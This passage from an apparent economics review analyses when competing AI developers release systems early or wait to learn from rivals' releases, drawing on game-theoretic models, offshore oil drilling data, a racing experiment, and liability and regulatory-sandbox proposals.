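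At a correlation of 0.5, 240 of every 1,000 pairs of firms have one safe system and one unsafe one. If both release early, everyone learns which system is safe, and the firm that made it takes the whole later market. If only one releases early, that firm has the unsafe system in 120 of these pairs. The waiting firm sees the failure and, with a detection rate of 70 per cent, stays out even after a clean test, so nobody gets to use its safe system. In the other 120 pairs, the waiting firm has the unsafe system. Its test misses the fault in 36 of them, and the firm takes 40 per cent of the market from a safe competitor. The average loss from these mistakes is 0.149 per pair. The loss disappears under perfect correlation, when no pair has one safe and one unsafe system, and under perfect testing, when the waiting firm always knows whether its own system is safe.

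A firm can gain by waiting even at zero correlation, when it learns nothing about its own system from its rival's release. If the rival fails, it leaves the market, and the firm that waited may have all the later customers to itself. Choi and colleagues describe this as free-riding on the rival's exit (Remark 2). With a prior risk of 60 per cent, a detection rate of 80 per cent and no first-mover advantage, a firm whose rival releases early expects 0.224 from waiting and 0.220 from releasing early as well. Both firms wait and earn 0.41 between them, although they would earn 0.44 if both released early.

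That loss is small, and in this example it arises only at detection rates between about 79 and 82 per cent. The argument also holds only if the rival is more likely to fail than to succeed and customers blame only that rival. If a catastrophe turned people against similar products from every developer, the developer that waited would have little market left to take over.

Free-riding also depends on how much business a firm loses by releasing second. In the perfect-correlation example, waiting for the rival beats joining it only if the early firm keeps less than 75 per cent of the later market. If it kept 90 per cent, both firms would want to release early. For systems with a prior risk of 20 per cent and a liability of 5, the limit is 62.5 per cent. Delaying a product that is probably safe means giving up likely sales. At the 60 per cent share in the example, such a firm would earn 0.32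 by waiting and 0.30 by joining its rival, so the temptation to free-ride is slight.

In the results of Choi and colleagues, with a liability of 1 and a first-mover share of 60 per cent, free-riding contributes to too little early release only at prior risks between about 55 and 73 per cent. At higher risks, the firms would not want an early release even if they maximised their combined profit.

### Evidence from offshore oil

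Oil companies have faced a similar choice. Hendricks and Porter (1996), in *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, studied 2,255 leases that the US government sold off the coasts of Texas and Louisiana between 1954 and 1979. Each lease gave a company the right to explore one tract of seabed, about 5,000 acres on average. Neighbouring tracts often share geological features, so companies can learn something about their own chances from a neighbour's well. Before a sale, companies had only seismic surveys. After it, they had five years to start drilling or lose the tract.

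The incentive to wait was strong. An exploratory well cost about $1.5 million in 1972 dollars, and only half of the drilled tracts were productive. If a neighbour drilled first, a company could avoid some of its own dry wells. Hendricks and Porter value that saving at roughly half the cost of a well, or $750,000. Waiting three months, about the time it takes to drill, cost only the interest on an expected profit of $3.65 million, or about $36,500 at 1 per cent a quarter.

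A company would therefore wait if it thought there was even a 5 per cent chance that its neighbour would drill in the next quarter. In equilibrium, each of the two neighbours drills with about that probability every quarter until the other does or the lease is about to end. There is a 15 per cent chance that neither drills until the last quarter. If they coordinated, neither would need to wait past the second quarter, because by then the company that waited would have the other's result.

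The companies' behaviour fits this fairly well. They drilled many tracts soon after the sale, then a shrinking share of those that remained, until drilling rose sharply just before the leases expired. In areas where the government had sold more than 20 tracts at once, companies drilled 32 per cent of the tracts in the first year, 15 per cent of those still undrilled in the third, and 30 per cent of those still undrilled in the fifth. They never explored 24.3 per cent of all the tracts in the sample, even though the winning bids on those tracts averaged $2.86 million. That share is close to the 25 per cent that the simple model predicts.

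A deadline can cause a late rush of drilling for other reasons. A company might delay drilling to put off spending money, or because it hopes for a better oil price. But real prices barely changed for most of the period, and companies drilled the promising tracts early and the lower-quality ones late. The size of a company's original bid also became a poorer guide to whether it would drill as time passed, as one would expect if companies were learning from wells nearby.

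The more direct evidence of learning is weaker. Companies tended to drill more where others had been active, but the number of successful wells nearby did not have the clear effect Hendricks and Porter expected. They suggest that news of a find may have travelled more slowly than news of the drilling. Unmeasured differences between areas could also explain some of the pattern. The study provides good evidence that companies delayed strategically, but it doesn't show exactly what they learned by waiting.

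It also suggests why rivals may not solve the problem by agreement. Companies could legally bid together, and they often arranged to share revenue from a common pool. But they interpreted seismic data differently, and a company that explained its interpretation to a neighbour might lose an advantage in future auctions. Coordination may have worked better in areas with few tracts. In areas with ten or fewer tracts, drilling had ended before the final year in about 65 per cent of cases.

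Ownership could matter too, because a company with many tracts in an area has a reason to drill one of them first and use the result to decide about the rest. The data weakly support this, but the effect is not statistically significant. If the same holds for AI, a developer with several products built on the same model might be more willing to go first, since it could apply what it learns to each of them.

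Oil drilling differs from AI release in some important ways. A dry well mainly costs the company that drilled it, while an unsafe AI system can harm people who had no say in its release. Oil companies can see a neighbour's rig, and a find is hard to hide for long, but an AI developer may never learn of a rival's failure. An oil company can't do anything about a dry tract, whereas a developer may be able to use a rival's failure to find and repair a flaw in its own system. A developer can also keep testing while it waits, so it may benefit from the delay even if nobody else goes first.

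Above all, a lease protects the company that waits. Nobody else can take the tract for five years, and the company's oil will still find buyers if a neighbour strikes oil first. A developer that waits can lose its customers to a rival. It also has no fixed deadline, so the waiting may not end as it did in the Gulf, with a rush to drill in the final months of the lease.

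## The view that fear of coming second prevents waiting

A developer that waits has no lease to protect its market. It may learn from its rival's success that its own system is probably safe, but by then the rival may already have most of the customers. On this view, the lesson is worth less than the sales a firm loses by waiting, so developers will release early even when they would all do better if they all waited.

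*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, gives two examples of the pressure. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "Code Red" after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on key benchmarks, and moved resources away from planned products. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safety measures lagged behind its models' capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. Developers clearly watch each other, but neither company was deciding whether to wait for the outcome of a rival's release.

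### What a firm gains by going first

In the model of Choi and colleagues, the gain from going first is easiest to define when tests catch every fault. No unsafe system is then on the market in the second period, so a safe firm with an unsafe rival gets all the later customers, whoever was first. The order matters only if both systems are safe. A firm that released alone in the first period then keeps a share k of the later market, where it would otherwise have had half. Its expected gain is

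δ × Pr(both systems safe) × (k − ½),

where δ is the later-period weight. A firm that comes second loses the same amount, because its share, 1 − k, is as far below one half as k is above it.

Suppose the prior risk is 60 per cent, the two periods count equally, and a safe early firm keeps 90 per cent of the later market. The gain from going first is 0.064 if the two firms' risks are independent, 0.112 if their correlation is 0.5, and 0.16 if the systems are always safe or unsafe together. Each firm's own risk stays at 60 per cent, but the chance that a safe firm's rival is also safe rises from 40 per cent to 70 and then to 100. A safe firm is therefore more likely to have to compete for later customers when the risks are more correlated, so it benefits more from a head start.

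Correlation makes less difference when the systems are probably safe anyway. At a prior risk of 20 per cent, the probability that both are safe rises only from 64 to 80 per cent as the correlation goes from 0 to 1.

The firm must weigh this gain against its expected loss in the first period. With a liability of 1, a release at 60 per cent risk loses 0.20 on average if it lasts a single period. Since perfect tests would reveal everything that a release could, the firms' combined profit is highest if neither releases early. But a firm that releases alone bears the whole expected loss, while two firms that release together bear 0.10 each, so a firm expects to lose less from an early release if its rival also releases early.

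With perfect tests, Choi and colleagues' Proposition 4 implies that both firms in this example release early if the gain from going first is more than 0.20, whatever each expects the other to do. If the gain is less than 0.10, both wait. Between these values, each firm wants to do the same as its rival. With a first-mover share of 90 per cent, the firms wait if their risks are independent. If the correlation between their risks is above about 0.38, a firm that expects its rival to release early will also release early.

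Firms with safer products have more to lose by coming second. The system with a prior risk of 20 per cent and a liability of 5 also has an expected first-period loss of 0.20, but at a correlation of 0.5 both systems are safe 72 per cent of the time. If the first-mover share is above 64 per cent, each firm releases early when its rival does. Above 78 per cent, each releases early even if its rival waits.

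### A larger first-mover share

In the last section's perfect-correlation example, the first-mover share was 60 per cent, so each firm wanted the other to go first. The table below raises only that share, to 90 per cent, and keeps the prior risk at 60 per cent and both liability and the later-period weight at 1.

| What the firms do in the first period | Payoff to each firm |
|---|---|
| Both release early | 0.10 |
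| One releases early, one waits | 0.16 to the early firm, 0.04 to the other |
| Both wait, β = 0.9 | 0.143 |
| Both wait, β = 0.95 | 0.171 |

The payoffs in the second row have swapped, so the firm that goes first now earns four times as much as the one that waits. A firm that waits still learns for certain whether its own system is safe, but it now gets only a tenth of the market in which to use that knowledge.

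At a detection rate of 90 per cent, a firm earns more by releasing early than by waiting, whether its rival releases early (0.10 against 0.04) or waits (0.16 against 0.143). The result is a race to the bottom in which both release early and earn 0.10 each, although both would earn 0.143 if they waited. A promise to wait would not hold, because either firm could gain about 0.017 by breaking it.

At a detection rate of 95 per cent, a firm does slightly better by waiting than by releasing alone, so it waits if it is sure its rival will wait. If it expects its rival to release early, it still releases early too. Both outcomes are equilibria, and both firms prefer the one in which they wait. Choi and colleagues call the early-release equilibrium a race driven by FOMO, the "fear of missing out".

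Even a mild fear of coming second is enough to stop a firm from waiting. If it waits and its rival releases early, it loses 0.06 compared with releasing early too. If it releases early and its rival waits, it loses only about 0.011 compared with waiting too. It will therefore release early if it thinks there is more than about a 15 per cent chance that its rival will. With perfect tests, the threshold would be 40 per cent.

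Here, unlike with the weaker test, a believable promise would be enough, because neither firm would want to break it if it trusted the other. In Qi's model, voluntary commitments can also sustain a delay, as long as everyone can see them and detect a breach. Anthropic's withdrawn pledge shows that a firm may not keep a commitment if its rivals have not made a matching one.

### How risk and similarity change the outcome

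In the general case of Choi and colleagues, where liability is 1, the distortion that competition can cause shifts from a race to the bottom to too little early release as the prior risk rises from one half, and then disappears (Propositions 8 and 9). A higher risk increases the first-period loss and leaves fewer cases in which both systems are safe, so a head start is worth less.

Races can occur at higher levels of risk when the first mover keeps a larger share of the later market. If it keeps 60 per cent, races can occur up to a prior risk of about 55 per cent, and if it keeps 90 per cent, up to about 64 per cent. Above a prior risk of two thirds, the firms do not race, however large the share is. Above about 73 per cent, neither firm releases early, which maximises their combined profit.

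A distortion can occur within these ranges, but only at particular detection rates and correlations. The ranges leave out races driven by fear, because Choi and colleagues assume in calculating them that firms choose the equilibrium both prefer. Without that assumption, races can also occur at prior risks where too little early release would otherwise be the only distortion.

The paper's formulas give the following detection rates for a race when the prior risk is 60 per cent and the first-mover share is 90 per cent.

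| Risk correlation | Both release early whatever they expect | Fear of missing out can make both release early |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 82–91% |
| 0.5 | 82–84% | 84–100% |
| 1 | 82–93% | 93–100% |

At detection rates below about 82 per cent, the firms do not race in any of these cases, because their combined profit is highest when both release early. Testing at these rates is too poor a substitute for learning from the market. As tests improve, waiting becomes the better plan for the firms jointly before it becomes the better plan for each firm individually, so a race can begin.

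Correlation between the two systems' risks makes a race more likely because it raises the gain from going first and lowers the combined profit from releasing both systems early. With a prior risk of 60 per cent, at least one system is safe 64 per cent of the time when the risks are independent, but only 40 per cent of the time when they are perfectly correlated. Because releasing both is less likely to yield a safe system, the firms would more often prefer to wait if they could coordinate.

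When there is too little early release, correlation generally makes that worse too, because a rival's release reveals more and each firm has more reason to let the other go first. The exception is when correlation becomes high enough that waiting maximises the firms' combined profit, so waiting is no longer a mistake. This exception matters very little in practice. At a prior risk of 60 per cent, it can occur only when the detection rate is within a band less than one percentage point wide, at around 82 per cent.

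If a firm's own test outweighs its rival's result, the firm would release after a clean test even if its rival had failed. It therefore loses no useful information by releasing at the same time as its rival, and Choi and colleagues prove that the rival's early release can only strengthen the firm's incentive to release early (Lemma 14). With a correlation of 0.5, a detection rate of 85 per cent and the other values in the table, a firm does about 0.005 better by waiting if its rival waits. If the rival releases early, the firm does about 0.086 better by releasing early too.

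Good tests therefore give a firm a reason to wait for its own test results, but they also remove its reason to wait for a rival's release.

The analysis so far has assumed that competing firms divide a fixed profit. Choi and colleagues also let competition reduce that profit slightly, as lower prices would. In the cases they examine where races already occur, this widens the range of conditions that force a race. Early release becomes less attractive to each firm individually, but it loses appeal faster as a joint plan.

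### Is the advantage real?

These results depend on a first-mover share that nobody has estimated for AI. Like Choi and colleagues, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* lists user data, switching costs and AI-assisted research as advantages, but not all of these depend on releasing first.

The advantage from AI-assisted research, which Choi and colleagues take from Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), depends least on an early release because it comes from using a model inside the company. A developer that delays a release to do more testing gives up sales, but its researchers can keep working with the model if internal use is safe enough.

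A developer does need users to collect user data, but the advantage may be weaker than it looks, for the reasons that Choi and colleagues take from Hagiu and Wright's *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy* (2025). The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* goes further and calls the concern overstated, but it also argues against early antitrust intervention, so it takes a side in the policy dispute. An established developer also collects data through its existing products, so it might lose little data by delaying a new one for a few months.

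Switching costs are the most direct reason to expect a large first-mover share. A company that has built a product around one AI model has learned its weaknesses and adapted its software to them. But switching costs can also protect a developer that waits, because its existing customers may stay until its new system is ready. The two-firm model leaves this out because both firms start without customers. The fear of coming second should be strongest for a new entrant, or for any developer of a new kind of product that has no customers yet.

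Choi and colleagues point out that the first-mover share might also include a premium for proven safety, since the first system has a record of safe use and a newcomer usually has only test results. That premium can't explain a large share if the risks are perfectly correlated, because the early firm's success would prove that the newcomer's system was safe too.

Rankings of AI models show that technical leads are short. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into an index of models' capabilities. GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year ...*, the lead changed 17 times after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median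 lead lasted about seven weeks.

Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download for free, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives the narrow gap as a reason to doubt that a company could keep a market advantage without continuing to improve its models.

If an early lead strongly reinforced itself through better technology, leaders would probably stay ahead for longer. The short median lead is therefore some evidence against a very large first-mover share, but it isn't strong evidence. The median is for individual models, so a developer that replaces its own best model could stay ahead for longer than seven weeks. More importantly, market share doesn't depend only on capability. Customers may stay with a product that has fallen behind, or choose one for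 its price or because it works with their other software. Estimating the first-mover share would require tracking how many customers switch after a second developer releases a comparable product.

Short leads could even make developers hurry more. An AI system that will be out of date in a few months has little time to earn money, and a long delay might use up most of it. In the model, δ would be small because the second period would be worth little. A small δ shrinks every later payoff, including the gain from going first, so the firm decides mainly on what it expects to earn at once. If that immediate payoff is positive, it releases early whatever its rival does. Some hurried releases may therefore have nothing to do with the fear of losing customers for good.

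### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race where speed is risky. They recruited participants online and matched them in pairs, and each participant played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward 1 step, and unsafe development 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it.

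Unsafe development also earned players more in each round. A player who chose it against a safe rival earned 2.4, while the rival earned 0.6. If both chose unsafe development they earned 2 each, and if both chose safe development they earned 1 each. But choosing unsafe development raised the risk of a setback at the end, in which a winner or tied player would lose everything. This risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

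Coming second greatly reduced a player's earnings. Over nine rounds, the average length of a race, two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 each. If one of them instead faced a rival who always chose unsafe development, that player would earn 5.4.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. Players did not choose unsafe development significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and the clearest was that players responded to their rivals. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival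 had just chosen it.

The finding in the paper's title is less secure. When both players had just chosen safe development, those further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe development, but this difference was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. But among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. All these patterns come from exploratory analysis, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against concluding from them that one player's choice affected the other's next choice.

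The experiment also can't show whether people would give up a useful lesson to avoid coming second, because it offered no such lesson. Players could see a rival's choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. But setbacks came only at the end, and each player's risk depended only on their own choices, so a rival's setback would have revealed nothing about a shared danger. The results are consistent with one firm's haste encouraging another's, but they don't show how much the chance to learn would slow either firm down. A closer test would give both players technologies with related hidden faults and let one player see the other's outcome before deciding.

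### Reducing the pressure to go first

Choi and colleagues base their policy advice on cases where an accident would harm society so much that neither firm should release early. Besides raising liability, they suggest reducing the first-mover advantage and the similarity between the firms' technologies, the two conditions that make a race more likely. Governments could support open-weight models, so that customers have cheaper alternatives to the leader's product. They could also give academic researchers more computing power and data, as the National AI Research Resource does in the United States, hoping to encourage more varied approaches.

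These two aims can conflict. If many companies adapt the same open-weight model, their risks become more alike. An open-weight release is also hard to reverse, because its developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded. Much of the case for learning from a release depends on the theoretical model's assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period.

A smaller first-mover advantage can also replace one distortion with another. In the perfect-correlation example, a first-mover share of 60 per cent led to too little early release when the detection rate was 70 per cent. Too little early release matters less if the harm to others is large, because society may then want the firms to wait even when releasing early would raise their combined profit. But at prior risks above two thirds, changing the first-mover share doesn't change which of the two distortions can arise,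 apart from races driven by fear.

More varied technology also has a drawback, since a rival's failure then gives other developers less warning about their own systems. It would not remove the fear of missing out either. Suppose the two firms' risks are independent, the prior risk is 60 per cent, the first-mover share is 90 per cent, and tests catch 85 per cent of unsafe systems. Each firm earns 0.234 if both wait and 0.220 if both release early. But a firm that waits while its rival releases early earns only 0.198, so a firm that expects its rival to release early will still do the same. Choi and colleagues accept that governments may have few ways to change these conditions, and suggest that direct rules based on risk, such as the EU's AI Act, may be necessary.

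Qi's model shows how such rules could go wrong. In it, two firms each make their system better and safer by working on it longer, and neither learns from the other's release. Suppose a system closes the gap to full quality at a continuous rate of 100 per cent a year and firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a year. A firm without a rival would release after about 2.4 years. Two competing firms would release after about eight and a half months if the first mover got 60 per cent of the market, and after only a month if it got 90 per cent. Qi also argues that each additional competitor makes the race worse. If so, policies meant to bring more developers into the market could worsen it too.

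Qi then considers a rule that makes firms wait for a fixed time between declaring a system ready and releasing it. If the rule imposed a three-month wait on the firms with a 60 per cent first-mover share, they would declare their systems ready three months sooner and release them on the same date as before. The systems would reach about 37 per cent of full quality instead of 51, because Qi assumes that firms stop improving a system once they have declared it ready. A minimum quality standard avoids this problem in Qi's model, if regulators can define one. In the model of Choi and colleagues, by contrast, a firm uses the delay to test its system and withholds it if the test finds a fault. Whether a compulsory delay would help depends on what developers do during it and whether their tests can find the faults that matter.

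## The view that a release is the wrong way to find out

The arguments for and against waiting have so far been about the firms' profit, but most of the harm from a dangerous AI system could fall on people who have no share in that profit. A release is an experiment on these people, and they may be better off if both firms refuse to go first. Critics of learning by release also doubt that a developer could always undo a harmful release, or that anyone would survive to learn from it.

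### When society should prefer to wait

In the model of Choi and colleagues, a safe product earns its maker a profit of 1 and gives consumers a benefit of C in each period, so society gains 1 + C. If a release is unsafe, society loses D.

In the earlier example, the two systems are always safe or unsafe together, the prior risk is 60 per cent, the two periods count equally and each firm's test has a detection rate of 70 per cent. If both firms release early, society gets two periods of benefits with probability 0.4 and suffers the harm once with probability 0.6, so its expected net benefit is 0.8(1 + C) − 0.6D. If both wait, the benefits last for only one period, and the harm occurs if the systems are unsafe and at least one test misses the fault. The probability of harm is then 0.6 × (1 − 0.7²), or 0.306, so the expected net benefit is 0.4(1 + C) − 0.306D. Early release is better only if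 D is below about 1.36 times 1 + C.

Suppose consumers gain as much from a safe product as the firm does, so that C is 1, and society loses 5 from an unsafe release. With a liability of 1 and a first-mover share of 60 per cent, both firms wait, although together they would earn 0.106 more by releasing early. Society loses 1.4 on average if they release early and 0.73 if they wait. Waiting looked like a mistake when judged by the firms' profit, but it leaves society 0.67 better off, even after counting the profit they lose.

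Waiting is still worse for society, on average, than never releasing either system, because each firm will release its own after a clean test. With private tests this weak, waiting is never the best of the three plans, since any harm D large enough to make early release worse than waiting also makes no release better than either. The table shows how this changes with better information. Each figure is D divided by 1 + C.

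| What each firm knows after waiting | Early release is best | Waiting is best | No release is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own test result, β = 0.7 | Below 1.33 | Never | Above 1.33 |
| Its own test result, β = 0.9 | Below 0.82 | 0.82 to 3.5 | Above 3.5 |
| Both test results, β = 0.7 | Below 0.73 | 0.73 to 7.4 | Above 7.4 |

In the last row, firms share their test results, whereas the paper assumes they keep them private. If the tests err independently, sharing the results of two mediocre tests does more to strengthen the case for waiting than raising each test's detection rate to 90 per cent.

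In Proposition 10, their general result, Choi and colleagues compare early release by both firms with waiting by both. They show that below some value of δ, itself greater than 1, a larger harm always counts against early release, and a large enough harm makes waiting better for society. Above that value, a larger harm counts in favour of early release, because early release puts all the harm in the first period, while waiting puts it in the second, where δ multiplies it. In the example, the dividing value is 1/(1 − β²), or about 1.96.

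With ordinary discounting δ is at most 1, so waiting is better under the proposition when the harm is large. δ could exceed 1 if the second period lasted much longer than the first. But the model multiplies both benefits and harm by δ, while a longer period adds years of benefits without making a single catastrophe any worse. The case for early release when both δ and D are large therefore looks weak. If both plans would bring heavy losses, society would do better with no release at all.

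It follows that, when D is large and the periods count equally, a race to the bottom that hurts the firms also hurts society.

### What liability can correct

The usual economic remedy is to make firms pay for the harm they cause. Making them pay for all of it would go too far in this model, because a firm receives only part of the benefit from a safe product. Choi and colleagues' rule is to set the firm's liability so that

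L = D/(1 + C).

A firm then bears the same fraction of the harm as of the benefit. If C is 1, both fractions are one half, and the firms' combined payoff from any plan is exactly half of society's. The plan that is best for the firms jointly is therefore also best for society, even if that plan is never to release.

The rule doesn't remove each firm's motive to move first. In the earlier race, liability was 1, which is what the rule requires if C is 1 and D is 2. With perfect correlation, and with the first-mover share and detection rate each at 90 per cent, both firms still released early. Together they earned 0.20, and society got 0.40. If they had waited, they would have earned 0.286 and society would have got 0.57.

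By the paper's formulas, a liability above 1.2 would stop this race, because each firm would then prefer to wait whatever it expected the other to do. But firms facing that liability would also turn down some releases that were worth making. A regulator would also need to know the first-mover share to set the liability.

Some harms are too large for any firm to pay. If D is 100 and C is 1, the liability should be 50, but a company with only 10 to lose will act as if its liability were 10. In a single period with no rival, it would release at any risk below about 9 per cent, although society would want the risk to be below 2 per cent. Insurance could raise the amount a firm can pay, but Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, cite reports that major insurers are trying to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. A catastrophe on the scale that some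 researchers fear might also leave nobody alive to collect compensation.

Guerreiro and colleagues also point out that the effect of liability depends on what the developer believes about the risk. Suppose D is 20 and C is 1, so the rule sets L at 10. A developer who thinks the risk is 5 per cent expects to gain 0.45 from a one-period release. A regulator who thinks it is 20 per cent expects society to lose 2.4. The developer goes ahead with the release even though the liability is set correctly and the developer can afford to pay it.

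A tax on the expected harm, paid before release, could in principle correct for the developer's optimism. But the regulator would have to know how optimistic the developer is, and the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it is.

### If a release can't be undone

All these comparisons assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system without causing further harm. In the earlier example of a lone firm with a prior risk of 20 per cent and a liability of 5, an early release was worth 0.6 on that assumption. If the firm could not withdraw an unsafe system, it would expect to lose 0.2 per period, or 0.4 in total.

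A firm that can't reverse its release learns just as much from it but can't act on what it learns, so the information is worth nothing to that firm. A rival that waited can still act on it. Irreversibility therefore gives each firm another reason to let the other go first. If the harm in the two-firm example continued through the second period, early release would be better for society than waiting only if D were below about 0.45(1 + C), instead of 1.36(1 + C).

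A developer can't always reverse a release or the harm it causes. It can't recall an open-weight model, and switching off a system that runs on its own computers doesn't undo what people have already done with it. Switching the system off may also be difficult once users depend on it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of ChatGPT in secondary schools, where it might be impossible to stop students using it even if it became clear that it harmed their learning.

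In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, and if it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether this disaster is coming, but each year without it makes it less likely. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that it is coming and, if so, it arrives at a rate of 10 per cent a year. Ten years without it would lower the probability that it is coming to about 27 per cent.

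In this model, society does best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster once a disaster seems unlikely. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt it too fast. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that when the potential damage is large, it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster. The faster it improves, the more harm it could do by the time society discovers the problem, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with the large benefits still to come.

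These results rely on the assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But in a model by the economist Joshua Gans, people learn about harms by using the technology. According to a summary by Guerreiro and colleagues, this can justify faster adoption if society can reverse that adoption.

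The disagreement depends partly on which harms people have in mind. Researchers can study how well a model writes fraudulent messages while few people have access to it, but they may need millions of users to find out whether the model makes people lonely or changes how they vote. A fault that appears only in wide use strengthens the case for a release, but many people will have been exposed to it by the time anyone finds it.

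### Disasters that leave no one to learn

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, so neither can use what it learned. The likelihood of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has developed its technology, whether or not anyone uses it. A firm that holds back a finished system while working on the next one therefore makes nobody safer.

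A firm that stops developing keeps earning from what it has already built, although its rival's progress may reduce those earnings. The risk disappears only when both firms have stopped. Suppose another month of work would raise a firm's profits by 3 per cent if its rival stood still. If the chance of disaster in that month is above 3 per cent, the firm would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. If the rival carries on, the firm that stops gives up profit without removing the risk.

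Each firm needs to see whether its rival has stopped. If both can see this immediately, neither goes past the point at which it would stop if its rival stood still. If the news travels very slowly, both may race forever, which makes the disaster certain eventually. With fast but imperfect monitoring, they stop somewhat late, because each would like to see the other stop first. When each firm suspects that the other might never stop, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster news can even make it harder for them to stop together, because each loses less by waiting for confirmation.

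In a second model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and resume development while safety research advances at a steady rate. Firms in this model have more trouble restraining themselves if they can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. A rival still learns from a release how far the other firm has got, but not whether its system is safe.

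Neither model includes smaller accidents that might warn the firms before the disaster. If such accidents happen and rivals hear about them, developers could still learn from each other's failures.

### The case for learning by release

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has defended the opposite position. In an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, he said that he expected serious risks in cybersecurity and biology, and that longer-term risks were probably hard to imagine precisely. But he believed that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn." OpenAI calls releasing systems in steps and learning from each one "iterative deployment."

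The two-period model partly supports this argument. A test has a detection rate of zero for faults that nobody has thought to look for. In the example, firms that waited for such a test would lose a period of benefits and then release at the same 60 per cent risk, so they would do better to release immediately or never.

Which of these is better depends on D, and iterative deployment is partly an attempt to keep D small. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, a developer may find a problem while the harm is still limited. But one version's good record may be weak evidence about the next, especially if the danger comes from a new capability.

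Guerreiro and colleagues propose testing AI systems through smaller releases, with a regulator, rather than the developer, deciding how widely to release them. The regulator first either allows a full release or requires beta testing with a limited number of users. If it requires testing, it then uses the results to approve a wider release or order the system's withdrawal. The regulator acts on its own estimate of the danger, so it doesn't need to know what the developer believes. In their model, this achieves the best outcome for society, which liability alone does not when developers are too optimistic.

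An earlier version of the work, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo, 2023), found instead that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough to achieve the best outcome. When testing was cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability came close, even if developers could not pay for all the harm they caused. The choice of remedy seems to depend heavily on the details of the model.

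The size of the trial matters because each additional user adds to the harm but usually reveals less than the one before. Suppose the chance of getting an answer rises with the square root of the number of users. A trial with a quarter of the users needed to guarantee an answer would then have a 50 per cent chance of providing one, and a trial with a hundredth of them would have a 10 per cent chance. When the risk is high enough to call for a trial, a developer would generally choose a larger one than a regulator would, because the developer ignores most of the harm to others and underestimates the danger.

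Regulators have tried this approach elsewhere through "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms test products with limited numbers of users. Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 regulators have adopted sandboxes since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them for financial products in 2015. But their model assumes that harm to others grows in proportion to the number of users, which fits fraud or misinformation better than a weapon that a single user could build. The model also assumes that the developer can reverse the trial.

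The model has only one developer, so it leaves out the race between firms. Applying the scheme to two firms might help with the race as well. If a regulator limited both firms to small trials during the same period, neither could take most of the market by going first. The regulator would also see both sets of results and could act on a fault that only one trial had exposed, much like the firms that shared their test results in the table above.

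### What a rival learns from a limited release

Developers sometimes restrict a release without being told to. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues say its purpose was to learn about possible risks before wider deployment. They add that when they first presented their paper, people often thought it implausible that firms would hold back for this reason.

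A developer learns much more from its own limited release than a rival does. Suppose each firm's prior risk is 60 per cent, the correlation between the firms' risks is 0.5, and a small trial would expose an unsafe system half the time. If the trial goes well, the developer's estimate of its own risk falls to 43 per cent. Suppose also that rivals would hear of only two in five of the faults exposed by such trials. They would then learn of an unsafe system 20 per cent of the time, so v is 0.2. A rival that hears nothing lowers its estimate of the risk from its own system only from 60 to 57 per cent.

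The choice of users also limits what a rival can learn. If a developer admits only organisations it trusts, the trial may show whether the system makes dangerous mistakes when they use it, but it reveals little about what criminals would do with it. A rival planning to sell to the general public would be wrong to treat a lack of incidents in such a trial as evidence that misuse is unlikely.

If the developer later widens the release, the trial may have gone well, or competitors may only have been catching up. Under the two-stage scheme, a regulator with no sales at stake would decide whether to widen it. If everyone knew that the regulator had seen the full results and would refuse approval whenever the trial exposed a fault, approval would lower the rival's estimate to 51 per cent, and refusal because of a fault would raise it to 80 per cent.

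## How alike the failures of different developers' systems are

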